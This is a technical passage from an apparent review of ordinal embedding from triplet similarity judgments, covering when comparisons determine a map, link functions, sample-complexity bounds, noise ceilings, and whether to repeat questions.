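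Items that lie on a curve or a surface need separate treatment because they never fill a region of the surrounding space, however many there are. For items on a sphere, Coda and Arias-Castro (2026) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* that error-free anchored comparisons still determine the map if the items densely fill some patch of the sphere. The researcher has to know that the items lie on a sphere, and the result excludes the trivial map that puts everything at one point. Since the sphere's centre and size are fixed, the comparisons leave only rotations and reflections undetermined.

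A circle is harder, because the items must fill slightly more than half of it. Coda and Arias-Castro use a half-circle to show why. Halving every angle squeezes the items into a quarter-circle but keeps their distances in the same order, so no answer changes. Straightening the half-circle into a line can preserve the order too. A researcher who used hues from only half of the colour circle therefore could not tell, even from error-free answers, whether those hues lie on a curve or a straight line.

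### What hesitation adds

So far we have assumed that the person always answers a given triplet the same way. But in the utensils example, when a person's answers varied, their frequencies provided information about the distances that error-free answers did not.

A researcher who knows that the link is logistic can work backwards from such a frequency. If the person picks j over k with probability p, then

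$$D_{ij} - D_{ik} = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

In the earlier example, the items are at 0, 1 and 3. If the item at 1 is the anchor and the person picks the item at 0 in 95.3% of the answers, the formula gives −3, which is the difference between the squared distances, 1 − 4. In practice, estimating p well takes many answers, especially when p is close to 100%.

A researcher who knows only the differences between squared distances can't yet calculate the distances. Suppose four items lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3. With the first item as the anchor, the researcher learns that the squared distances to the others are a, a + 3 and a + 8, for some unknown a. With the second item as the anchor, the squared distances to the first, third and fourth are b, b and b + 3. Both a and b are the squared distance between the first two items, so a = b. Linking the remaining anchors in the same way leaves a as the only unknown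 for the whole map.

*Landmark Ordinal Embedding* (Ghosh, Chen and Yue, 2019) builds an algorithm on this step. The algorithm estimates relative distances from each of a few landmark items and uses the symmetry of distances to line up the results. One constant remains unknown, because adding the same amount to every squared distance doesn't change the differences between them. Torgerson's method of triads had a similar unknown constant, but that one applied to the distances themselves.

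With very few items, there is no way to determine the missing number. On the map of the mug, the bowl and the glass, the squared distances were 1, 1 and 2. Adding 1 to each gives another triangle, with squared distances of 2, 2 and 3, and every answer has the same probability under both.

### Recovering the missing number

Jain and colleagues prove that the problem disappears once n, the number of items, is greater than d + 2, where d is the number of dimensions. In that case

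$$D = C + \lambda_2(C)\, J$$

D is the table of squared distances, as before. J is a table of the same size with 0 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else, so adding a multiple of J adds the same amount to every squared distance between different items. σ is the average of those squared distances. The answer frequencies determine the part of D that remains after removing this average, C = D − σJ.

An eigenvalue of C is a number λ for which some list of weights v, not all zero, satisfies Cv = λv. By the theorem, the second-largest eigenvalue, λ₂(C), always equals σ, the missing average.

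The items at 0, 1, 2 and 3 can serve as a check, since n = 4 and d + 2 = 3. The six squared distances are 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 and 9, so their average is 20/6, or 10/3. Subtracting it gives

$$C = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -7 & 2 & 17 \\ -7 & 0 & -7 & 2 \\ 2 & -7 & 0 & -7 \\ 17 & 2 & -7 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of this table are 6, 10/3, −8/3 and −20/3. The second-largest is 10/3, as the theorem predicts. Adding 10/3 back to every off-diagonal entry restores the squared distances 1, 4 and 9.

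The weights that belong to this eigenvalue, 1, −3, 3 and −1, show why the formula works. They add up to zero. If we multiply them by the items' positions, or by the squares of those positions, the results add up to zero as well. A squared distance on a line is xᵢ² − 2xᵢxⱼ + xⱼ², so all three parts cancel and Dv = 0. And because the weights add up to zero, Jv = −v. It follows that

$$Cv = Dv - \sigma Jv = \sigma v$$

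so σ is an eigenvalue of C. In d dimensions the weights have to satisfy d + 2 such conditions, one for their sum, one for each coordinate and one for the squared distances from the origin. With more than d + 2 items, suitable weights always exist. Jain and colleagues also prove that only one eigenvalue can be larger than σ, which is why it is always the second.

Once the researcher has D, standard methods turn it into coordinates. Jain and colleagues conclude that, as the number of randomly chosen questions grows without limit, their estimate converges to the person's space, including its overall size. In principle, four items on a line or five on a plane are enough for this convergence, whereas error-free answers determine a map only as the number of items grows.

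### When the link function is wrong

All of this depends on knowing how the person's hesitation relates to distance. The mildest failure is not knowing how much noise there is. Suppose the link has the logistic form, but with an unknown noise level s:

$$P(j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left((D_{ij} - D_{ik})/s\right)}$$

A researcher who assumes that s is 1 will recover every squared distance divided by s, so the map will have the right shape but the wrong size. This hardly matters for a single person's map, but it matters when comparing people. If one person's map is larger than another's, the first person may perceive bigger differences or may answer more consistently, and the researcher cannot tell which from the frequencies. If s varies from question to question, for instance because some anchors are unfamiliar, the shape will also be wrong.

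Assuming the wrong form of link distorts the shape even when the noise is constant. In the earlier example, the person judged the mug to be more like the bowl than like the glass 73% of the time. The logistic link correctly gives a difference of 1 between the squared distances. A researcher who assumed the ratio rule would conclude that the squared distance from the mug to the glass is 2.7 times that from the mug to the bowl, when it is actually twice as large.

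A wrong link can also fit the data perfectly. Suppose a person's hesitation over items at 0, 1, 2 and 3 depends on the distances between them, but the researcher assumes it depends on the squared distances. The researcher will then mistake the distances 1, 2 and 3 for squared distances. Four points on a line cannot have these squared distances, but the points (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) do. This map predicts the frequency of every answer exactly, but it has two dimensions too many and places the end items only 1.7 times as far apart as neighbouring ones, instead of 3 times. More answers about these four items would not reveal the mistake. The researcher would have to try the other link and notice that it needs only one dimension.

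Other mistakes are easier to detect. If a person follows the logistic link but clicks at random on a tenth of the trials, no option will be chosen more than 95% of the time, however close it is. With the item at 0 as the anchor, a researcher who ignores the random clicks will infer that the squared distances to the second and third items differ by 2.3, and those to the third and fourth by 2.8. The squared distances to the second and fourth should therefore differ by 5.1, but the choice frequencies for that pair give only 2.9. Checking whether such differences add up is a useful test of a link function, although the staircase would pass it.

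In all of these examples, the person still picks the closer option more than half the time. A researcher who doesn't trust any particular link can therefore repeat each question, keep only the majority answer, and treat it as free of error. This discards the information in the frequencies, and how well the answers determine the distances again depends on how densely the items fill the space.

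## How the number of judgments grows with items and dimensions

If a person's judgments fit a map with d dimensions and contain no errors, many of the answers about n items follow from the others, so a researcher can skip most of the questions. The number of questions the researcher still has to ask depends on whether all the inferred answers must be right or some mistakes are acceptable.

### Counting the possible patterns

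Jamieson and Nowak (*Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, 2011) worked out a minimum number of judgments by adding items to a map one at a time and counting the possibilities at each step.

Suppose the mug, the bowl and the glass are already on a plane and we want to add the hammer. The line midway between the mug and the bowl separates the places closer to the mug from those closer to the bowl. Three items make three pairs, and the three midway lines cut the plane into six regions. Each region gives a different order of the three items by distance from the hammer, so all six orders are possible. Once the hammer is placed, there are six pairs, and their midway lines cut the plane into 18 regions. The four items can therefore be ordered by distance from a fifth in only 18 of the 24 conceivable ways.

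If r(k, d) is the number of orders in which a new item can rank k items in d dimensions, then

$$r(k,d) = r(k-1,d) + (k-1)\,r(k-1,d-1)$$

with r(1, d) = r(k, 0) = 1. The last term counts the regions that the k − 1 new dividing lines add. For 31 items on a plane, the formula gives 103,851 orders, out of about 8 × 10³³ conceivable ones.

An anchored comparison has two possible answers, so q answers can distinguish at most 2^q cases. Sixteen answers can distinguish only 65,536 cases, which is too few to place the 32nd item. Placing it can therefore take at least 17 questions, even if the researcher knows exactly where the other 31 are. *Active Ranking Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) gives a method that comes close to this minimum when the other positions are known. For n items in d dimensions, it needs slightly more than d log n well-chosen questions on average.

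For large k, r(k, d) is roughly k^(2d)/(2^d d!), and its logarithm grows like 2d log k. The logarithms for all n items add up to a total on the order of dn log n. For 32 items on a plane, multiplying the 31 region counts gives about 2³⁵⁰ patterns, so no strategy can be guaranteed to determine every answer in 350 questions, even if it chooses each question based on earlier answers. An odd-one-out judgment has three possible answers and can provide up to 1.58 bits, which lowers this minimum by more than a third but doesn't change how it grows.

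Jamieson and Nowak found no useful upper limit on the number of patterns in two or more dimensions. A theorem that Hugh Warren published in 1968 supplies one. Each answer depends on whether the difference between two squared distances is positive or negative, and that difference is a polynomial of degree 2 in the coordinates. Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning*, apply Warren's theorem to show that d-dimensional maps can produce at most

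$$\left(\frac{8eM}{nd}\right)^{nd}$$

patterns of answers to M questions, provided M is at least nd. For all 14,880 questions about 32 items on a plane, this is less than 2⁷⁸⁸. The full list of 14,880 answers therefore contains at most 788 bits of information. In general, both counts grow like n to the power dn, apart from a constant factor in the exponent.

Even 788 questions may not be enough, because an answer supplies a full bit only when the question splits the remaining patterns evenly, and such a question may not exist. Sorting the other items by their similarity to each anchor in turn determines every triplet judgment about 32 items in at most about 4,900 questions, without using the geometry. Jamieson and Nowak conjecture that well-chosen questions can reduce the number to the order of dn log n, and a later section describes algorithms designed to do this.

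### Why random questions miss a few answers

Choosing questions at random works far worse. Jamieson and Nowak prove that, for n items, the number of random questions must grow like n³ to have better than an even chance of determining the answer to every question. The total number of possible questions also grows like n³, so researchers can't ask an ever smaller share of them as they add items.

Their proof again adds one item at a time. The region that contains the new item has at least d boundaries, and the researcher has to ask the question that corresponds to each boundary, because no other answer shows which side of it the item is on. A random sample is unlikely to include all of these questions unless it includes most of the possible questions.

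Suppose a researcher wants to determine the answers to all 14,880 triplet questions about 32 items on a plane by asking only some of them. If any one item moves while the others stay still, an answer eventually changes, and except in rare coincidences only one changes at first. The maps just before and just after the change agree on the other 14,879 answers, so nobody could infer this answer from the rest. Each item is involved in at least one such question, and a question involves only three items, so there must be at least 11 of these questions. A random 90% of all questions would include all 11 with a probability of at most 0.9¹¹, or 31%. For an even chance, the researcher would have to ask about 94%, or nearly 14,000 questions.

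In each of these questions, though, the two options are almost equally far from the anchor, and a real person would probably hesitate between them. Eleven wrong answers out of 14,880 would reduce a map's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A researcher who wants to predict new answers can ignore these errors, and random questions then do much better.

### Getting most of the answers right

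Suppose the researcher wants a map that is right about at least 90% of the questions. A map that is wrong about more than 10% has less than a 90% chance of matching the person's answer to a random question, and less than a 0.9^N chance of matching N of them. The candidate maps produce fewer than 2⁷⁸⁸ different patterns of answers, so the chance that any map this inaccurate matches all N answers is below 2⁷⁸⁸ × 0.9^N. This falls below 5% when N reaches about 5,200, so a map that matches that many random answers is very likely to be right about at least 90% of the questions.

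The same calculation for other values shows that the number of answers needed grows like dn log n divided by the error the researcher will tolerate. This calculation assumes error-free answers. If the person makes mistakes, their own map will conflict with some of their answers, so the researcher can no longer discard every map that conflicts with an answer.

Jain and colleagues prove a bound for this case. They score a map by a penalty that is small when the map strongly favours the answer the person gave and large when it strongly favours the other one. R is the average penalty on a new random question, G* is the person's own map and Ĝ is the fitted one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

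$$R(\hat G) - R(G^*) \le 8L\gamma\sqrt{\frac{18\,dn\ln n}{N}} + L\gamma\sqrt{\frac{288\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}$$

- The left side is the extra penalty from using the fitted map instead of the person's own.
- γ is a limit on the size of the map, namely the largest squared distance between any item and the centre. L is the steepest rate at which the penalty can rise, which is 1 for the logistic penalty.
- The first square root contains the dn log n baseline divided by the number of answers, N. If a map has twice as many dimensions, keeping this term the same takes twice as many answers.
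- The second square root allows for an unlucky draw of questions. It doesn't depend on n or d, and is usually much smaller than the first.

Halving the bound takes four times as many answers, because N is under a square root. In the error-free case above, halving the tolerated error only doubled the number of answers needed.

The constants in this bound are very large. For 32 items on a plane, dn ln n is about 222. If γ and L both equal 1, keeping the first term to at most 0.1 requires N to be 115,200 × 222, or about 26 million. For comparison, a map that gives every option a 50% chance has an average logistic penalty of 0.69. There are only 14,880 different questions, so the person would have to answer each one more than 1,700 times. The bound is therefore useful for seeing how the number of answers grows, but not for planning an experiment.

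Jain and colleagues also bound the error in the estimated squared distances, after subtracting their average, when the link function is known. The number of answers again grows like dn log n, but the constants are much larger, because a nearly certain answer reveals little about how much farther away the rejected option is. For the logistic link, the formula includes the factor 16e^(12γ), which is about 2.6 million when γ is 1. The mean squared error shrinks like 1/√N, so by this bound, halving the typical error takes 16 times as many answers.

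### The size of the map instead of its dimensions

The d in this bound comes from a loose step in the proof, where Jain and colleagues bounded the sum of all the items' squared distances from the centre by √d × nγ. *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics* (Jain, Mason and Nowak, 2017) points out that this sum can't exceed nγ if no item's squared distance exceeds γ. With the smaller limit, d disappears and the number of answers grows like n log n, multiplied by a factor that depends on γ. The paper also gives a rate for recovering the whole map, including the average distance that the earlier bound left out.

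Adding a dimension still usually increases the number of judgments needed. The items now differ in one more way, so their squared distances from the centre increase, and γ increases with them.

If γ stays the same as dimensions are added, the existing dimensions have to shrink and the distances become more alike. If the coordinates follow a normal distribution and the average squared distance from the centre is 1, the typical difference between two squared distances shrinks like 1/√d. In 50 dimensions under a logistic link, even the person's own map would predict only about 59% of answers correctly. It is then easy to come close to the best possible penalty, because that penalty is hardly better than the one for guessing.

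### Removing the logarithm

Alon and colleagues measure error as the share of wrong predictions and ask how many random answers are needed to keep it below a tolerance ε. For error-free answers, the number is on the order of

$$\frac{\min(nd,\,n^2)}{\epsilon}$$

apart from factors that grow slowly as ε shrinks. If no map fits all the answers, ε² replaces ε, and the guarantee is relative to the best map available. Both results come with matching lower bounds.

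The proof uses the VC dimension, a concept from learning theory. A set of M questions can be answered in 2^M ways. If every one of these ways has a map that fits it, the answers to some of the questions can't help predict the others. The VC dimension is the size of the largest such set, and the number of random answers needed for prediction is roughly proportional to it.

Warren's theorem limits how large such a set can be. A set of M = 8nd questions can be answered in 2^(8nd), or 256^(nd), ways. By the theorem, d-dimensional maps can produce at most (64e)^(nd) of these, or about 174^(nd). Some ways of answering therefore fit no map, so the VC dimension is below 8nd, which is 512 for 32 items on a plane.

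This count has no log n factor because it allows some answers to be wrong. Getting every answer right requires locating each item more precisely as more items crowd into the same space, and the number of bits needed per coordinate grows with log n. Getting 90% of the answers right takes about the same precision whether there are 50 items or 5,000.

When there are at least as many dimensions as items, the number of judgments needed grows as n². The order of the n(n − 1)/2 distances between items determines every answer. So even if a person's dissimilarities fit no low-dimensional map, predicting most of the answers takes on the order of n² judgments rather than n³, as long as the dissimilarities are symmetric.

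Alon and colleagues allow the questions to follow any distribution, as long as the test questions follow the same one. Their lower bound therefore applies to the worst-case maps and questions, and recovering a particular person's map may take far fewer judgments. When they trained neural networks on several collections of images, the error changed with the amount of data much as the theory predicts, but they note that it tended to be a small fraction of the predicted value.

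### Leaving out the close calls

Close calls are also the reason that the number of dimensions matters for prediction. Suppose that in every question the farther option is more than 1 + α times as far from the anchor as the nearer one. If α is 0.2, for example, one option is always at least 20% farther away. Alon and colleagues showed that the number of answers needed is then at least on the order of n/α and at most about n log n/α². Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin*, have since proved that the VC dimension is on the order of

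$$\frac{n}{\alpha^2}$$

for α up to 1, whatever the number of dimensions. The upper limit always holds. The matching lower limit requires α to be at least 1/√n and at least 1/√d.

Their proof projects the map onto a randomly chosen line. This loses most of the structure, but an item that was clearly farther away is still somewhat more likely to end up farther away. In the earlier example, the mug is at (0, 0), the bowl at (1, 0) and the glass at (1, 1), so the glass is 1.41 times as far from the mug as the bowl is. The bowl remains closer on about 65% of lines. In general, a random line preserves an answer with probability at least ½ + α/5, regardless of how many dimensions the map had.

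If a set of questions is much larger than n/α², some ways of answering it can't be fitted by any map with the required margin. Suppose instead that every way of answering had such a map, and that the answers were chosen by coin flips. The map that fits those answers could be flattened onto a suitable line and still fit at least ½ + α/5 of them. But a line has only one coordinate per item, which is too few to fit that many random answers so much better than chance.

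Arvanitakis and colleagues also ran simulations with up to 1,000 points from a 50-dimensional space and a margin of 0.2. They fitted maps with 16, 64 and 256 dimensions, and for a given number of points and answers the error was almost the same for all three. The results were similar for features that a neural network had computed from 5,000 photographs. This suggests that fitting more dimensions than necessary does little harm when the questions are clear-cut. The experiments don't test whether a true space with more dimensions needs more answers, because each experiment kept that number fixed.

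### How the results fit together

The table compares the results, leaving out constants and small logarithmic factors in ε.

| What the researcher wants | Questions | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer, with no errors | Chosen as well as possible | At least dn log n |
| Every answer, with no errors | Random | n³ |
| A share ε of predictions wrong, error-free answers | Random | min(nd, n²)/ε |
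| A share ε more wrong than the best map, noisy answers | Random | min(nd, n²)/ε² |
| A share ε of predictions wrong, error-free answers | Random, but only those with margin α | n/(α²ε) |
| A penalty within ε of the person's own map | Random, map of limited size | n log n/ε² |

The third and fifth rows are consistent, even though only the third depends on d, because the fifth covers only questions with a clear margin, both for fitting the map and for testing it. If the margin α is 1/√d, then n/α² is exactly nd, and the two rows agree. With 25 dimensions, this happens at a margin of 20%. For smaller margins, the nd limit is lower and still applies, because leaving out close calls can't make prediction harder.

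Clear margins are also rarer in spaces with many dimensions. If the coordinates follow a normal distribution, about two thirds of random questions have a margin of 20% in five dimensions, but fewer than one in ten do in 66. A researcher who keeps only the questions with clear margins avoids the dependence on d, but must discard most questions when there are many dimensions. The researcher also can't choose these questions in advance without knowing the distances.

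### The dn log n baseline

The product dn ln n is a convenient reference point for the size of a dataset. It has the same form as the minimum number of judgments needed to determine every answer and as Jain and colleagues' bound for prediction. The table gives its value in three cases and the time one person would need to give that many answers at three seconds each.

| Items | Dimensions | dn ln n | Share of all anchored comparisons | Time |
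|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 | 555 | 3.7% | 28 minutes |
| 100 | 10 | 4,605 | 0.9% | 3.8 hours |
| 1,854 | 66 | 921,000 | 0.03% | 770 hours |

One person could finish the first case in one sitting and the second in a few. The third case, for the large collection of object photographs, would take one person about 19 weeks of full-time work, so researchers have to pool many people's answers.

Doubling the number of dimensions doubles the baseline. Doubling the number of items somewhat more than doubles it, from 555 to 1,331 when 32 items become 64. Larger collections often have more dimensions too. A set of mugs may differ only in size, shape and colour, but adding animals and vehicles requires more dimensions to distinguish them. Most of the difference between the first and last rows comes from having 58 times as many items and 13 times as many dimensions, since the logarithm of the number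 of items only doubles.

The theorems establish only how the number of judgments grows, so they would still hold if we multiplied the baseline by a tenth or by a hundred. The baseline is therefore neither a minimum nor a guarantee. For 32 items on a plane it is 222 judgments, which is fewer than the 351 needed to be sure of settling every answer and far fewer than the 26 million in Jain and colleagues' bound. The base of the logarithm is also a convention, and using base 2 instead of the natural logarithm makes the baseline 44% larger.

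Studies therefore recommend different multiples of the baseline. Haghiri and colleagues' estimates for two-dimensional maps are about one and a half times the baseline, and the recommendation in the study of wood samples was about three times. The right multiple depends mostly on how consistently people answer and how much accuracy the researchers need, so they have to find it through experiments and simulations.

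### A guarantee for 1,854 objects

*VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound with explicit constants that researchers can use to plan a study. The VICE algorithm fits a map with no negative coordinates to odd-one-out judgments. It calculates the similarity of two objects by multiplying their coordinates on each dimension and adding the products, and predicts that people will keep the most similar pair together.

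The bound relies on rounding the coordinates, which makes the number of possible maps finite. The largest coordinate in the fitted maps was about 2.7, so rounding to the nearest half leaves seven possible values (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3). Muttenthaler and colleagues found that fairly coarse rounding hardly affected the predictions. A map of n objects in d dimensions has nd coordinates, so if each can take v values, there are v^(nd) possible maps. For 1,854 objects, 66 dimensions and seven values, that number has more than 103,000 digits.

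For any one of these maps, the accuracy on N random judgments is probably close to its accuracy on all judgments. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the first exceeds the second by ε or more is at most exp(−2ε²N). Multiplying by the number of maps gives an upper limit on the chance that this happens for any of them. Setting that limit to δ and solving for N gives

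$$N \ge \frac{nd\ln v + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

With an error tolerance of 0.1 and δ = 0.001, this becomes

$$N \ge 50 \times (122{,}364 \times \ln 7 + \ln 1{,}000) \approx 11.9 \text{ million}$$

That is about 13 times the dn log n baseline. Nearly all of the judgments come from the number of coordinates, each of which requires about 97. Raising δ from 0.001 to 0.05 would save only about 200 judgments, while raising the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.2 would cut the total by three quarters. Muttenthaler and colleagues' example uses five values instead of seven, which would reduce the total to 9.8 million.

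In practice, far fewer judgments were enough. VICE produced a map with about 45 dimensions from a dataset of about 1.5 million judgments, and the map correctly predicted 63.8% of new judgments. Guessing would get 33.3% right, and Muttenthaler and colleagues estimate that disagreement between people limits any model to 67.3%. Maps fitted to 5% of the training data, or roughly 70,000 judgments, also did much better than guessing.

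The formula would have guaranteed much lower accuracy. With 45 dimensions and the 1.35 million judgments left for fitting after Muttenthaler and colleagues set some aside, its tolerance is about 0.25, so a map that was right about 64% of the fitting judgments might be right about only 39% of new ones.

The gap arises partly because the proof adds up the risk of the researcher being misled by each possible map, as if these risks were separate. Two maps that differ by half a unit in one coordinate of one object give nearly the same answers, so if one fits the judgments well by luck, the other probably does too. The sum therefore counts the same luck many times.

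The guarantee also covers every map in the list, including those in which the objects have unrelated values on all 66 dimensions. People's judgments are much more regular. Most objects have values near zero on most of the dimensions that VICE finds, and VICE uses a prior that favours such maps. A researcher who knows that a hammer scores about zero on "edible" doesn't need 97 judgments to establish it. The bound doesn't reflect this knowledge because it depends only on the number of coordinates.

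## How much a noisy answer tells

The counts so far assume either that people make no errors or that they make them at some unspecified rate. Researchers can measure that rate by asking the same triplet again. A different answer from the same person shows inconsistency, but a different answer from someone else may also reflect a different similarity space. Asking more questions averages out inconsistency, but it can't make one similarity space fit two people who see things differently.

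### Asking the same person, and asking others

The largest measurement comes from Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. They collected 4.70 million odd-one-out judgments online from 12,340 people, using photographs of 1,854 objects. Some participants judged the same triplet twice, and their answers agreed about 86% of the time. When many people judged the same triplet, the most common answer was given only about 68% of the time on average.

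Researchers call such a figure a noise ceiling because it limits how accurate any model can be. A single map makes the same prediction for everyone, so at best it predicts the most common answer and is right about 68% of the time. The map that Hebart and colleagues fitted reached 64%, which is close to the limit for a shared map but 22 percentage points below people's agreement with themselves. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that pooling many people's answers makes sense if everyone has the same mental representation of the objects, but this gap suggests that people's representations differ.

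The 86% is probably too high. Hebart and colleagues call it an upper bound, because the second presentation came only 16 to 20 triplets after the first, and participants may have remembered their answer. A smaller problem works in the other direction, because two answers can disagree when either one was a slip, but a model that knew the person's usual answer would be wrong only when the new answer was a slip. Leaving memory aside, 86% agreement means such a model could be right 86% to 93% of the time, depending on how the slips are spread over the questions. By similar arithmetic, a 68% share for the most common answer means that two randomly chosen people agree on between 51% and 68% of triplets.

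Ceilings based on the most common answer are also slightly too high, because the researcher picks that answer after seeing the data. If two people each flipped a coin to choose between two options, the most common answer would still account for 75% of their answers on average. With 25 or more answers per triplet, as here, the effect is small. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) addresses it by calculating an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit is how well the average rankings of everyone who saw the same faces, including the participant, predict that participant's rankings. The lower limit leaves the participant out of the average.

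Memory matters less when the repeats come on different days. Haghiri, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison-Based Framework for Psychophysics*, had three people in a laboratory answer the same 2,000 anchored comparisons in three sessions on separate days. The items were 100 distorted versions of one landscape photograph. Each person's answers matched their own majority answer 89% to 91% of the time, but this figure is inflated because each answer counts toward the majority it is compared with. Two of a person's answers to the same question agreed only about 78% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips.

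The participants in that study differed little, so a map fitted to one person's answers predicted another person's almost as well as the first person's own. The distortions varied in only three settings, but when people compare mugs and hammers, one may attend to material and another to use. How much people disagree therefore depends on what they are judging, and a ceiling measured with one set of items may not apply to another.

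### Seven faces, four times each

Li, Malave and colleagues (2016), in *Extracting Human Face Similarity Judgments*, measured both kinds of disagreement in one experiment and compared triplets with ratings. They showed seven faces to 90 people and excluded two who didn't follow the instructions. Participants picked the most similar pair in each of the 35 possible sets of three, which amounts to picking the odd one out. They also rated all 21 pairs on a nine-point scale. Each person answered every question four times, giving 140 triplet judgments and 84 ratings.

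To compare the two formats, Li and colleagues converted the ratings into triplet judgments by taking the highest-rated of the three pairs as the answer. For each triplet, they then predicted that the next answer would be the most common one so far. Predictions from a person's own earlier answers were wrong about 23% of the time and predictions from other people's answers about 32%, compared with 67% for guessing. They conclude that people are inconsistent and also differ systematically in how they compare faces.

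Triplets gave better predictions than ratings when the data came from the same person, but about equally good predictions when the data came from other people. This favours triplets for mapping one person's similarity space. The comparison isn't entirely even, though, because converting the ratings discards the size of the difference between two ratings, and the ratings took 40% fewer questions.

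Prediction error stopped falling after about two repeats within a person, or about five people, but estimates of how often a person would choose each answer kept improving through the fourth repeat. A correct model would also show this pattern, because predicting the next answer requires knowing only which answer is most common, not how common it is. Li and colleagues, however, suspect that their model is somewhat wrong.

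### Bits per answer

An error-free anchored comparison supplies at most one bit. If every answer has the same probability p of naming the option that is really closer, the most it can supply is

$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

When an answer is correct with probability p = 0.85, it gives at most about 0.39 bits, so a researcher needs at least 1/0.39, or roughly 2.6, times as many answers as with no errors. Determining every answer about 32 items on a plane takes at least 351 error-free answers, or at least about 900 with 15% errors.

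| Answers that are right | Bits per answer, at most | Answers needed, relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 85% | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 34 |

The cost rises steeply near 50% because the information is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from chance.

By the same calculation, an answer supplies less information about a group than about the person who gave it. An error-free odd-one-out judgment can supply up to 1.58 bits. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two, each answer supplies up to 0.86 bits about that person's usual answers. If those answers match the group's most common answer 68% of the time, each supplies only about 0.36 bits about the group's most common answers. A researcher mapping the group's space needs about 2.4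 times as many answers to learn the same amount, though many people can share the work.

### Where the errors are

People's error rates vary from question to question. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* reports four answers to each triplet. All four agreed on 47% of the triplets, three agreed on 36%, and the answers split evenly on 17%. If every question had the same error rate, only 13% of triplets would split evenly at the same overall level of agreement. Some triplets must therefore be harder than others, or different groups of people must judge them differently.

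Victor and colleagues found a similar pattern in people who answered the same questions repeatedly. The estimated choice probabilities cluster near 0% and 100%, so most judgments are clear-cut.

*How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle* (2021) relates errors to distance. Online workers judged which of two pairs of items was more alike, and the researchers took the majority of three answers. Accuracy fell to about 50% when the two distances were similar. For photographs from 20 categories, errors almost vanished once one distance was more than 1.45 times the other. For Amazon products, substantial errors remained at every distance, but the researchers took the "true" distances from Amazon's catalogue, so some of these errors may be disagreements with how Amazon sorts its products.

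People also hesitate when both options are very unlike the anchor. Victor and colleagues give the example of asking whether a toothbrush or a mountain is more similar to an orange. *Measuring Human-perceived Similarity in Heterogeneous Collections* (2018) argues that forcing a choice in such cases is harmful because the algorithm then moves the anchor towards an option that should be nowhere near it. The study instead let people answer that neither option is similar, and treated this as evidence that both are far from the anchor.

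This hesitation is also evidence about the link function. If the squared distances are 100 and 110, the logistic link implies the person will almost never pick the farther option, while the ratio rule implies they will pick it 48% of the time. The ratio rule's figure is more plausible for the toothbrush and the mountain.

When errors are concentrated in some questions, the answers contain more information than the average error rate suggests. Suppose a person is certain about 70% of questions and flips a coin on the other 30%. They are right 85% of the time overall. A researcher who knows which questions were coin flips gets an average of 0.7 bits per answer, compared with 0.39 for one who doesn't. A fitted map helps identify those questions by showing which options are about equally far from the anchor.

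Close calls reveal little about which option is closer, but their frequencies reveal a good deal about distance. With a logistic link, a researcher who asks the same question r times can estimate the difference between the two squared distances with a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{r\,p(1-p)}}$$

Estimating the log-odds of a person's answer with a standard error of 0.5 takes 16 repeats of the question if they choose each answer half the time, and about 89 if they choose the same answer 95.3% of the time.

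### When to repeat a question

Asking a new question usually improves predictions of new answers more than repeating an old one does. Haghiri, Rubisch and colleagues tested this with simulated items in a three-dimensional space. They compared 2,000 triplets answered three or five times, keeping only the majority answer, with 6,000 or 10,000 triplets answered once. With 100 items, the new triplets gave more accurate predictions. With 20 items, repeats were slightly better when 10% or 20% of the answers were wrong, and worse when the error rate was higher.

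The number of items matters because 2,000 triplets are about 11 times the dn log n baseline for 20 items, but only 1.4 times for 100. Twenty items also allow only 3,420 anchored comparisons, so 6,000 random ones include many repeats anyway. The error rate matters because a majority vote of three cuts a 10% error rate to 2.8%, but a 30% rate only to 21.6%, which hardly makes up for asking a third as many different questions.

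Research on training image classifiers is more mixed. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, prove that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly if the workers are accurate enough. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added errors to the labels of handwritten digits and found that repeats became more valuable as errors increased, the opposite of the triplet simulation's result. One likely reason is that triplets overlap. A new question about the mug also helps to check earlier answers about it, so fitting the map already corrects some of the errors that a majority vote over repeated answers would correct.

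New questions are also better than repeats for testing which of two maps predicts more accurately. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Don't Label Twice* for questions with two possible answers, provided the test is large enough. If each answer is right with probability q, taking the majority of three multiplies the expected gap between the two maps' scores by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is 1.26 when q is 0.85 and never exceeds 1.5. Using the same number of answers for three times as many questions makes the average gap more precise by a factor of √3, or 1.73. The rule can fail if new questions cost more than repeats, which they don't with triplets, or if the errors favour the worse map.

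Recovering distances depends on answer frequencies, but a researcher who knows the link function doesn't have to repeat questions, because the map combines the evidence from different ones. Every comparison that involves the mug and the bowl helps to determine the distance between them, so 16 different questions can replace 16 repeats of one. In that case, the researcher should fit the map to the individual answers rather than to majority votes, though this can produce a poor map if the link function is wrong. Dorner and Hardt cite research on labelling in which fitting individual answers beat using majority votes when the model was right, but majority votes did better when it was wrong.

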